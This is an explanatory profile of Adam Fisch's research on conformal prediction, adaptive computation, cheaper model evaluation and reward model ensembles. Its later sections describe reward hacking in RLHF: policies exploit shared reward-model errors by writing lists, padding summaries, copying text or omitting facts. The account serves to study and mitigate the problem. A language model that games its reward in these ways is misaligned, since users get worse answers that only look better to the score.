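# Adam Fisch on reward model robustness, preference optimization and conformal methods

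## Career, early work and basic ideas, 2016–2021

Adam Fisch is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. Most of his work concerns how people can rely on models that are sometimes wrong. The part closest to AI safety is about reward models, which learn from human judgments to score how good a response is. Developers train language models to earn high scores from a reward model, but the scores contain errors, so a language model can learn to earn them without giving better responses. Several of his papers address this problem directly. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists him as seventh of twelve authors on *Helping or Herding?* (2023), first of eight on *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) and second of four on *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025). Nearly all his other publications are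 also joint work.

Fisch earned a degree in mechanical engineering at Princeton in 2015, with a thesis on a robotic vehicle. According to his CV, he then spent two years as a research engineer at Facebook AI Research (now part of Meta), where he co-wrote his first papers on question answering, beginning in 2016. In September 2017 he moved to MIT for a PhD under Regina Barzilay, and he also worked closely with Tommi Jaakkola. His thesis, *Conformal Methods for Efficient and Reliable Deep Learning* (2023), applies a statistical technique called conformal prediction to language, computer vision, drug discovery and medicine. He interned at Google and DeepMind before joining DeepMind as a research scientist.

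Fisch describes two aims on his homepage. One is to give rigorous estimates of uncertainty, so that people can safely use models that "inevitably make mistakes". The other is to save computation by using simpler models on easy inputs, where they may be good enough, as long as there is a tight bound on how much quality is lost. Both aims still appear in the latest papers on the dblp list, from June and July 2025, including one on the cheapest way to evaluate a model and another on a language model that varies how much computation it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word). The homepage has no talks or interviews on AI risk or governance, and his papers are the best guide to his views.

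### Reading and fact checking outside familiar data

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) presented DrQA, a system that had to find the answers to factual questions in 5,075,182 Wikipedia articles. In the usual reading comprehension test at the time, a model received the question together with the paragraph that answered it.

DrQA works in two stages. First, a search component with no learned parts compares the words and two-word phrases in the question with those in the articles, gives more weight to rare ones, and returns five articles. A neural network then reads every paragraph in those five, scores each position as a possible start or end of the answer, and returns the short stretch of text with the best score. The network was trained on about 87,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions that crowdworkers wrote while looking at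 a Wikipedia paragraph.

When given the right paragraph, the network matched the reference answer exactly on 69.5% of SQuAD's development questions. The score fell to 49.4% when it was given the whole article, and to 27.1% when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. Failed searches explain only part of the second drop, because the five articles retrieved contained the answer 77.8% of the time. If failed searches were the only added difficulty, the score should have been roughly 38% (77.8% of 49.4%), though this estimate is rough because the full system used a slightly simplified reader. Plausible sentences in the wrong articles probably account for the rest of the loss. Chen and colleagues also point to the questions, which can become ambiguous without the paragraph their writers were looking at.

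To get more training data, Chen and colleagues used three other question sets. These came with answers but no paragraphs, so they ran the search component on each question and kept paragraphs that contained the known answer. Training on all the data together raised the SQuAD score to 29.8%, and the score on a set of questions about films from 24.5% to 36.5%. They attributed most of the gain to extra data that resembled the test questions, and less of it to skill that carried over from one dataset to another.

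In 2019, Fisch helped to organize a contest that tested how much of what question-answering systems learn from some datasets carries over to others. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) converted 18 question-answering datasets into one format, in which the answer is always a stretch of the given passage. Ten teams trained systems on six of the datasets. Another six were for checking progress during development, and the last six stayed hidden until the end. The passages ranged from Wikipedia and news to biology textbooks, film plots and transcripts of lectures.

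Systems were scored by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Baidu's winning system averaged 84.1 on the six training datasets and 72.5 on the 12 datasets outside its training data, where the organizers' baseline averaged 61.8. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so unfamiliar data doesn't account for all of the 11.6-point gap between the winner's averages. The winner even did better on the six hidden datasets (76.1) than on the six that teams could use during development (68.9).

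Systems that did well on familiar datasets also did well on unfamiliar ones, and the top three all started from XLNet, a newer pretrained language model than the baseline's BERT. Methods aimed specifically at generalization helped less. One team trained its system to hide which dataset a question had come from, so that it would learn features common to all of them, and gained only 0.4 points over the stronger baseline. Fisch and colleagues also gave their baseline some training examples from each of six target datasets. It improved by 4.6 points on average but caught up with the winner on only one of the six. In this contest, at least, a better general model helped more than a small amount of data from the right domain. The contest left out questions with no answer in the passage, so it did not test whether systems could recognize when not to answer.

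A model can also fail on a subject well covered in its training data if a small change in the text reverses the right answer. Fact checking makes this easy to test. For example, the claim might be that a film earned more than $100 million. One version of the film's Wikipedia article gives its earnings as $98 million. The next version changes only the figure, to $103 million, which reverses the correct verdict. A model that relies on the general similarity between claim and evidence will give the same verdict both times.

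In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built VitaminC, a dataset of contrastive evidence pairs. They collected over 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that had changed a fact and added artificial revisions of the same kind. To do well, a model has to detect slight changes in the evidence and adjust its verdict.

VitaminC is still in use. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) takes from it 5,227 test pairs whose verdict depends only on a number in the evidence, and estimates that about 47% of the dataset's real revisions change a number. It also counts 163,180 of the 488,904 claim-evidence pairs, or a third, as artificial revisions. For those pairs, the test depends on changes that annotators invented, which may not resemble those that Wikipedia's editors make.

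### Split conformal prediction

All of these benchmarks measure accuracy averaged over many questions. Someone with a single answer needs to know how far to trust it, and the model's own probability for that answer may be badly wrong. Conformal prediction corrects for this by returning a set of candidate answers, larger when the model is less certain, with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the right one. Nearly all of Fisch's work on statistical guarantees builds on it. The common "split" version dates to 2002 (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

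The method needs a trained model, a set of labelled examples that the model has never seen (the calibration set), and a score that is high when the model and the label disagree. For a question-answering model the score could be one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The user picks an acceptable error rate, α. With n calibration examples, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score of each calibration example and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
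2. Take as the threshold the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration scores and a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.83. The set then includes every candidate to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.17. It has one member if the model gives a single answer a probability of 0.95, and three if the model gives four answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

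The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. If the new example's score for its correct answer is exchangeable with the 99 calibration scores and there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them all. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or less, so the probability of this is 90%. Ties can only raise that probability. The argument holds regardless of how the model works or how good it is.

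A bad model still makes the sets larger, though. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores were pure noise, the method would reach 90% by returning a large random selection of possible answers. The usefulness of the sets therefore depends on the choice of score, even though the error rate is guaranteed.

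The guarantee is also an average over examples. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If a method's sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, it has 90% coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer), so it satisfies the guarantee but is useless to everyone in group B. Without further assumptions, no method can in general guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input. A designer can, however, require 90% coverage within each of a few groups chosen in advance, and can check coverage group by group.

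The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If someone calibrates once and keeps the threshold, long-run coverage will be somewhat above or below the target. With 99 calibration examples and a 10% error rate, long-run coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 1,000 examples, it typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 for most purposes.

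Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. A threshold set on Wikipedia questions carries no guarantee for questions about film plots, and the MRQA results show how much a model's accuracy can differ between the two. Extensions of conformal prediction handle some kinds of shift, but they require some knowledge or estimate of how the data have changed.

### Learning from human feedback

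Language models that answer open-ended requests pose a further problem, since there is often no single correct answer to check against. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the correct answer with a learned score. It starts from a language model that already follows instructions reasonably well, called the reference policy. (A "policy" is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses.) People compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score each response, and the developers then train the policy to produce high-scoring responses.

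To get from comparisons to numbers, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each observed preference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses this loss as the standard for all the designs it covers.

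The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction. The absolute level of a reward therefore has no meaning by itself. The comparisons also do not directly constrain the reward of a response unlike any that people have judged, so the reward model extrapolates in such cases.

This is a reason not to let the policy chase the reward without limit. The usual objective has two parts:

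expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's. It is zero when the two are identical, and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are rare under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this movement. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 2, the higher-scoring one gets 88% of their combined probability at β = 1, 98% at β = 0.5, and 62% at β = 4. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that does without a separate reward model, starts from the same formula.

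Best-of-n uses a reward model without training the policy further. The system samples n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger n makes the selection stronger, and it too moves the output away from the reference policy, though slowly. The KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64.

Both methods select responses with high scores, but a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The stronger the selection, the more the overrated responses matter. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses are poor but contain something that the reward model overrates so much that they beat every other response. The reward model would appear reliable on 99% of randomly chosen responses. Yet best-of-16 would return a bad response for about 15% of prompts,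 and best-of-64 for about 47%, while the measured reward kept rising. Earning a higher score by exploiting the reward model's errors in this way is called reward hacking, or overoptimization.

Reward hacking is partly the problem of unfamiliar data again, but here the optimization causes the shift. Even if a developer tests a reward model carefully on the reference policy's responses, the trained policy's responses are not exchangeable with them, because training has selected them for their scores. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, but it works the same way whether a reward is deserved or mistaken. If the reward model overrates a bad response by 3 points, the optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by e^(3/β), the same factor as for 3 points of real quality.

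## Statistical guarantees for model outputs and evaluations, 2020–2025

Conformal prediction controls how often a set of answers contains the right one, but not how large the set is or how much computation it takes to produce. Both matter when a question has thousands of candidate answers. At MIT, Fisch worked on making the sets smaller and reducing the computation they require. He also used similar statistics to save computation inside a model and to provide guarantees for generated text. At DeepMind, he turned to evaluating models with fewer human labels.

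### Smaller sets and selective answers

In *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020) counted a set as correct if it contained at least one acceptable answer, since several may be equally good. They also ran the models that need the least computation first, so that more demanding ones had fewer candidates to score. Each extra stage could remove the right answer, so the method requires stronger evidence before discarding a candidate. If the examples are exchangeable, the final set still contains an acceptable answer at least as often as the target rate. On open-domain questions with an 80% target, the standard method returned 454 candidates on average, and the looser definition of success cut this to 59. The cascade returned 58, with half the scoring that the same models would have needed without early discarding.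 In drug screening, it saved only 21% of the scoring and enlarged the sets from 43 to 62. When a task has little data, *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) produces smaller sets by drawing on related tasks, which it assumes are exchangeable with the new one. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) strictly limits the number of wrong answers in the set, but no longer guarantees coverage.

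A system can also decline to answer. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) trains a selector on top of a fixed model to reject inputs on which the model's confidence is misleading. Among the remaining answers, those with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. The selector can keep uncertain answers as well as likely ones, because an accurate confidence of 60% can still be useful. The training method is also meant to prepare the selector for data unlike its training data.

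### Stopping computation early

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes every input through all its layers, even when the answer is clear after a few. In *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021) added a small classifier after each layer of a 24-layer model so that the model could answer early. A second small network estimates the chance that the early answer matches the full model's. The system stops at the first layer where this estimate exceeds a threshold.

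To set the threshold, they ran calibration inputs through all 24 layers. For each input, they kept the second network's highest estimate among the early answers that differed from the final one. For a 10% tolerance, they set the threshold above about 90% of these estimates. On a new input exchangeable with the calibration inputs, the system agrees with the full model at least 90% of the time. Calibration needs no labels because it compares early answers only with the full model's.

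At this tolerance, the system used an average of 9 of 24 layers to classify film reviews and agreed with the full model on 94.4% of them. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 90.8%. The guarantee would have allowed it to fall to 84% if every disagreement had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Schuster and colleagues reported a speed-up of about 1.8 times on film reviews and news topics, or 2.7 times if the small classifiers run in parallel with the next layer. Fact checking on VitaminC was harder, requiring 15 layers on average, and the simpler implementation saved only about 13% of the time.

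In generated text, each token depends on the ones before it, so one bad early exit can spoil the rest of the output. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), or CALM, can stop computation at a different point for each token, but its guarantee covers the whole output. Users can limit either the average difference from the full model's text, which requires only unlabelled prompts, or the average loss of quality measured against reference answers. If the calibration prompts and new prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chosen limit holds with 95% probability over the draw of the calibration prompts.

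Quality does not always fall steadily as the threshold gets looser, so a threshold that looks good on the calibration data may do so by chance. CALM handles this with Learn then Test, a 2021 method that treats each threshold as a hypothesis. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and tests whether the calibration data rule out too large a loss. It then tries looser thresholds until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed. If none passes, the model runs all its layers.

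Schuster and colleagues tried this on a model with eight layers in its decoder, the part that writes the output. When they allowed a quality loss of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model used 1.7 layers per token to summarize news, for an estimated speed-up of 3.5 times. A limit of 0.02 reduced the speed-up to 2 times. With the 0.05 limit, translation was 2.7 times faster. Question answering was only 1.6 times faster, because its short answers leave little generation to speed up.

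These gains came from the best of three confidence measures, which computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary after each layer. On the summaries, this roughly doubled the decoder's arithmetic, though much of it can run in parallel, so the method may save time without saving energy. The guarantees in both papers also limit only the harm from stopping early, so the full model's own errors can remain.

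### Errors that come in degrees

Coverage treats an error as all or nothing, but a system that outlines a tumour may miss 5% of it or 50%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction to errors of this kind. Fisch is third of the five authors. The system has a setting λ, with higher values making it more cautious, for example by marking more pixels as tumour. Let R(λ) be the average loss on n calibration examples, B the largest possible loss and α the target. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

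n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term allows for the new example having the worst possible loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the target is 10%, the average calibration loss must be at most 9.1% with 99 examples, and 9.9% with 999. The expected loss on a new exchangeable example is then at most 10%.

In a test on images of gut polyps with a 10% target, the system missed an average of 9.87% of the polyp area over 1,000 random splits of the data. In three more tests, on object labels, image categories and question answering, the average loss was within 0.05 percentage points of the target. The method therefore controls average error without being much more cautious than the target requires.

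Conformal risk control requires that more caution never increases the loss on any example. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. Two papers from 2026, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, study losses that don't meet it.

### Sets of generated answers

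Standard conformal prediction scores every candidate answer, which is impossible when the candidates are all possible texts. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling instead:

1. Sample a response from the language model.
2. Discard it if the model gives it too low a probability, adjusted for length, or if it overlaps too much with a response already in the set.
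3. Otherwise add it, and estimate how likely the set is to contain an acceptable response, for example from the score of its best member.
4. Stop if this estimate reaches a threshold or after 20 samples. Otherwise, sample again.

The method has to calibrate three thresholds, for quality, overlap and stopping. Quach and colleagues use part of the calibration data to find and rank promising combinations of thresholds, then test them in order on the rest with Learn then Test. Suppose the user accepts failure on 20% of prompts and wants 95% confidence in the calibration. If the remaining data has 100 prompts, a combination passes if at most 13 of them end without an acceptable response, because a true failure rate above 20% would produce 13 or fewer failures less than 5% of the time. The method then picks the passing combination that best balances small sets and few wasted samples.

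This guarantees that, with 95% probability over the calibration data, the sets contain an acceptable response for at least 80% of new prompts. Sometimes no combination of thresholds passes. For instance, if 20 samples contain no acceptable response for 30% of prompts, no thresholds can reduce the failure rate to 20%.

The experiments covered chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. A report was acceptable if an automatic labeller found the same 14 labels in it as in the radiologist's report. Summaries had to share enough wording with one written by a person, and trivia answers had to match a reference exactly. Over 100 trials, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, stopping rules that used the model's probabilities gave sets that were, averaged over targets, less than half the size of those from a rule that always drew the same number of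 samples. For the longer texts, the fixed rule's sets were competitive in size, but stopping based on the best response wasted far fewer samples.

Even when a set is guaranteed to contain an acceptable answer, the user still has to find it. A set of three X-ray reports can satisfy the guarantee even if two of them describe findings that are not in the image. Quach and colleagues added a separate guarantee for phrases, which in the experiments were whole sentences. The method splits the responses into sentences, scores each one and keeps those above a further threshold. With a 10% tolerance, all the sentences kept must be correct for at least 90% of prompts. This is stricter than requiring 90% of sentences to be correct, because one wrong sentence makes the whole prompt count as a failure. If each guarantee holds with 95% probability over the calibration data, both hold with at least 90% probability.

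The method could satisfy the sentence guarantee by keeping almost nothing, so its usefulness depends on how many sentences it keeps. It kept more when it used a classifier that scored each sentence separately than when it used the language model's own probabilities. One likely reason is that an earlier mistake in a report can lower the probability of a correct sentence after it.

Both guarantees are only as good as the definition of "acceptable". A summary can share much of its wording with a good one and still get a fact wrong. Quach and colleagues suggest that human judgments would be the most reliable test, though expensive. They also show that the guarantee still holds when a stricter automatic test is used instead, provided every response that passes it is acceptable.

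*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) describes a system that either gives one answer or abstains. The language model samples several responses and judges how similar they are, treating agreement as a sign of confidence. The system abstains when the confidence score is below a threshold. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) explains that conformal risk control sets this threshold to keep the hallucination rate under a chosen limit. Always abstaining would also meet the limit, so the key measure is how often the system still answers. On a dataset with long responses, it abstained less than baselines that used the model's probabilities, and on short trivia answers it did about as well as they did.

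### Evaluating models with few human labels

Developers also need to know how good a model is on average. People's ratings are accurate but expensive. An autorater, a model that judges outputs in place of a person, is cheap but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human ratings to correct a large number of automatic ones:

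estimate = average autorater score on all responses + average of (human score − autorater score) on the responses that people also rated.

Suppose an autorater passes 80% of 10,000 responses. On 200 other responses from the same source, human raters pass 140 (70%) and the autorater passes 156 (78%). Subtracting the 8-point difference from 80% gives an estimate of 72%. If the human and autorater ratings disagree on 20 of the 200 responses, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4.3 points, compared with ±6.4 points from the human ratings alone. The interval is narrower because the differences between the human and autorater ratings vary less than the human ratings do.

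The correction removes the autorater's bias however large it is. A bad autorater still makes the estimate less precise, though, and could even make the interval wider than human ratings alone would. A later version therefore weights the autorater by how well it tracks the human ratings, and at a weight of zero it uses only the human ratings.

Autoraters may be too generous with some kinds of response and too harsh with others, so a correction based on human ratings will be off if people happen to rate more of one kind. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, reduce this error by dividing the responses into groups, fixing how many people will rate from each, and applying the correction within each group. They then average the results according to each group's share of the data. Each group has its own weight for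 the autorater's scores, and groups where the autorater is less certain can get more human ratings.

In experiments that used the autorater's own scores to form up to ten groups, 300 human ratings of summaries gave about as precise an estimate as 600 would have without an autorater. On this dataset, prediction-powered inference narrowed the confidence interval by about 10% without groups and by as much as 20% with them. If average human and autorater scores are the same in every group, grouping alone doesn't help, though separate autorater weights can still help when the autorater is noisier in some groups than in others. The guarantee is weaker than a conformal one because the intervals reach their stated coverage only as the samples grow large. Software for this kind of evaluation now exists. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) cites both the stratified method and GLIDE, a library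 for evaluating generative and agentic systems.

These methods leave open how many human ratings to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, with Fisch as joint lead author, work out the answer from the raters' costs. The cheap rater scores every response and the expensive rater scores a random share of them. For a fixed budget, the share that minimizes the expected squared error is

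√[(cheap cost / expensive cost) × E / (V − E)],

where E is the cheap rater's mean squared error, measured against the expensive rater, and V is the variance of the expensive ratings. In the example above, V is 0.21 and E is 0.10, the rate of disagreement. If a human rating costs 100 times as much as an automatic one, people should rate about 9.5% of the responses. If it costs 10 times as much, they should rate 30%. Once the autorater disagrees with people on about 21% of responses, it is no longer worth using in this scheme, even at a hundredth of the price.

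The method can also use the expensive rater more often on responses where the cheap rater is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, a collection of head-to-head comparisons. To reach a typical error of five points, the method needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have required. The expensive rating was the majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash judgments, so the result measures agreement with Gemini, not with people.

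The necessary settings came from comparisons between other models. A developer without such data must first buy some expensive ratings (200 in the experiments), and the gains in that case were smaller. Targeting difficult responses added little on most datasets because the autoraters predicted their own mistakes poorly. Targeting would often have saved much more with perfect knowledge of these mistakes.

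### When deployment differs from calibration

The main objection to conformal guarantees is that deployment data rarely resemble the calibration data. Users change what they ask, and a conversation breaks the independence assumption because each prompt depends on the last. Quach and colleagues explicitly exclude both cases. The failure is also easy to miss because the prediction sets still look normal as their coverage falls.

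One way to correct for differences between calibration and deployment data is to reweight the calibration examples. If medical questions make up 10% of the calibration data but 30% of the deployment data, each medical example should count three times as much as before, and each of the others about 0.78 times as much. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control keeps its guarantee under such weights if the weights are correct and the relation between questions and correct answers has not changed. Developers have to estimate the weights, however, and reweighting cannot help with kinds of questions that are missing from the calibration data.

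For other shifts, Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the increase in expected loss using the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. In the simplest case, with independent examples and losses between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.05 can raise a 10% expected loss to at most 15%. The bound is reassuring only if the distance is known to be small. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable. In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024), Ulmer, Zerva and Martins generate text using the calibration examples closest to the current context. They report smaller sets with good coverage in translation and language modeling.

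Fresh data are a more dependable remedy. Early-exit systems can recalibrate on recent inputs without labels. The 2025 evaluation method collects its expensive ratings on the responses being evaluated, so settings taken from other models can make the estimate less precise but not biased.

Reweighting is simple to set up for a language model trained on a reward, because each response's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, but a few responses carry most of the total weight as the new policy moves away from the reference. At a KL divergence of 3, 1,000 calibration responses have an effective sample size of at most about 50, by the usual measure. Developers would then need new human judgments of the trained policy's own responses, at the point where its reward scores are least trustworthy.

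## Reward model ensembles and their limits, 2023–2024

One way to guard against a reward model's errors is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how well this works in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Fisch is a co-author of the paper but not one of its four core contributors.

### Reward models that agree until they are used

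Eisenstein and colleagues used T5, an older family of Google language models, in their experiments. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

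The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that the source article supports. For the first two, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For the third, they learned from examples of whether one text follows from another, so they could score a summary without comparing it with others.

On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest reward models scored the preferred summary higher 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so accuracy gave little reason to choose one model over another. When two of them scored the same 16 new summaries, they ranked the same one highest 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% if they came from different runs, compared with 6% by chance. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that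 good accuracy on familiar data does not determine how a model will score unfamiliar responses.

Selection also inflated the scores. As n rose from 1 to 64, the average score of the chosen summary rose by 2.21 points, as scored by the model that chose it. The gain was 89% as large when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when scored by models from different runs. The gap remained in larger models. In RLHF, reward models' scores agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

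In 2022, Bai and colleagues used one reward model for RLHF training and a second, trained on separate comparisons, to check the result. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this check understated reward hacking because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

### Combining the scores

Scores from different reward models are not directly comparable, because the absolute level of a reward has no meaning. One model may score every response to a prompt at around 10 and another at around 0. Averaging the scores still works, since adding a constant to every response's score does not change which response ranks highest. Taking the minimum fails because it would always use the score from the lowest-scoring model, and the other models would have no effect. Taking the median can fail in a similar way.

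Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the training loss of the models that learned from comparisons:

0.01 × (reward of preferred response + reward of rejected response)².

A penalty used in training reward model ensembles pushes the two rewards in each pair to opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same kind of penalty and calls it crucial and often overlooked. Without it, a wide spread of scores may look like uncertainty when the models just have different zero points.

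The researchers compared four rules for combining five scores: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement. Suppose a poor response scores 3 from one model and −1 from each of the other four. The mean is −0.2, the median and minimum are both −1, and the mean minus the standard deviation is −1.8. A better response that scores 0.5 from all five models would win under every rule, although the poor one would win if only the first model were used.

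No rule can correct an error that all the models share. If all five models score a poor response at 1.5, for example, the standard deviation is zero and every rule returns 1.5, so the poor response beats the better one.

### Gains over a single reward model

Two automatic judges compared the results with the reference policy's responses. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data; the researchers prompted it to choose the better response. The table shows how often the larger reward model scored the best of 64 Reddit summaries above one from the reference policy. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five reward models.

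| Size of each reward model | Single model | Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble with different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

How the ensemble members differed mattered more than the choice of rule. At the largest size, pretrain ensembles, whose members have different pretraining seeds, won 88.3% to 90.0% of the time, depending on the rule. Fine-tune ensembles, whose members share one pretraining run, won 86.7% to 87.3% of the time.

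An ensemble is less clearly better than one larger model. On Reddit summaries, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models did no better than a single 3-billion-parameter model (85.0% against 85.3%), despite having more parameters in total. On the dialogue task, with the best of 32 responses, the ensemble did slightly better (79.2% against 77.9%).

When PaLM 2 judged the outputs, ensembles also beat single models on both tasks. With best-of-n, its judgments gave pretrain ensembles a significant advantage over fine-tune ensembles on Reddit summaries, but not in dialogue.

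RLHF moved the policy much further from the reference policy than best-of-n did, and reward hacking became visible. Using reward models with 770 million parameters, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 on Reddit summaries. The average score from the larger reward model fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for policies trained with a single reward model, and from 1.66 to 1.56 for those trained with a fine-tune ensemble. With a pretrain ensemble, it rose from 1.85 to 2.04. With the smallest reward models, it fell in all three cases. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model, which suggests that a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models shares some of their errors.

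### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined how the responses changed during RLHF. They identified five hacks that survived even with a pretrain ensemble:

- In the dialogue task, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that they copied from the post also doubled.
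- Factual summaries became shorter.
- Factual summaries also contained fewer numbers.

The human comparisons only partly explain these patterns. People slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and RLHF exaggerated both preferences. But preferred and rejected dialogue responses were lists equally often, so this count doesn't show that people liked lists. In the factual task, leaving out details is an easy way to avoid contradicting the article. All the reward models could learn to reward this strategy, which may be why ensembles of either kind helped little there.

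Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to ensemble members agreeing confidently on some responses far from their training data, though they tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad responses. Suppose five models learn from summaries of 100 to 150 characters that slightly longer ones are better. The data don't show where this stops being true, so all five may give a 300-character summary a high score. Optimization pushes the policy towards such responses, and the ensemble's agreement makes their high scores look reliable.

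Other measures of uncertainty may fail in the same way if they ignore how far a response is from the training data. The paper recommends methods that represent this distance explicitly, and cites work on conformal prediction that reweights calibration examples for a new distribution.

### A more optimistic result with synthetic labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In place of human raters, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, which labelled the comparisons and later scored the trained policies. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

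Sampling up to 12,500 responses per prompt caused no overoptimization when responses were ranked by the ensemble's minimum score, or by its mean score minus a multiple of the variance. Ranking by the plain mean did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In RLHF, the first two methods needed a KL coefficient of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

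The papers probably differ in large part because they count different things as errors. In the synthetic experiment, the reward models learned to imitate the gold model, which later judged the policies. If the gold model overrated long answers, a policy that wrote long answers would appear to have improved. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and a judge from outside the training process, and they looked for reward hacks in the responses themselves. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave it more opportunity to exploit the reward.

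The papers' results on averaging reward model scores conflict less than they seem to. Coste and colleagues selected from far more responses than Eisenstein and colleagues did, and used smaller reward models in their main experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that more cautious ways of combining scores did slightly better than the mean for their smaller models on Reddit summaries.

Both papers used automatic judges and models that are small by today's standards, so their exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But shared errors also appear in newer experiments.

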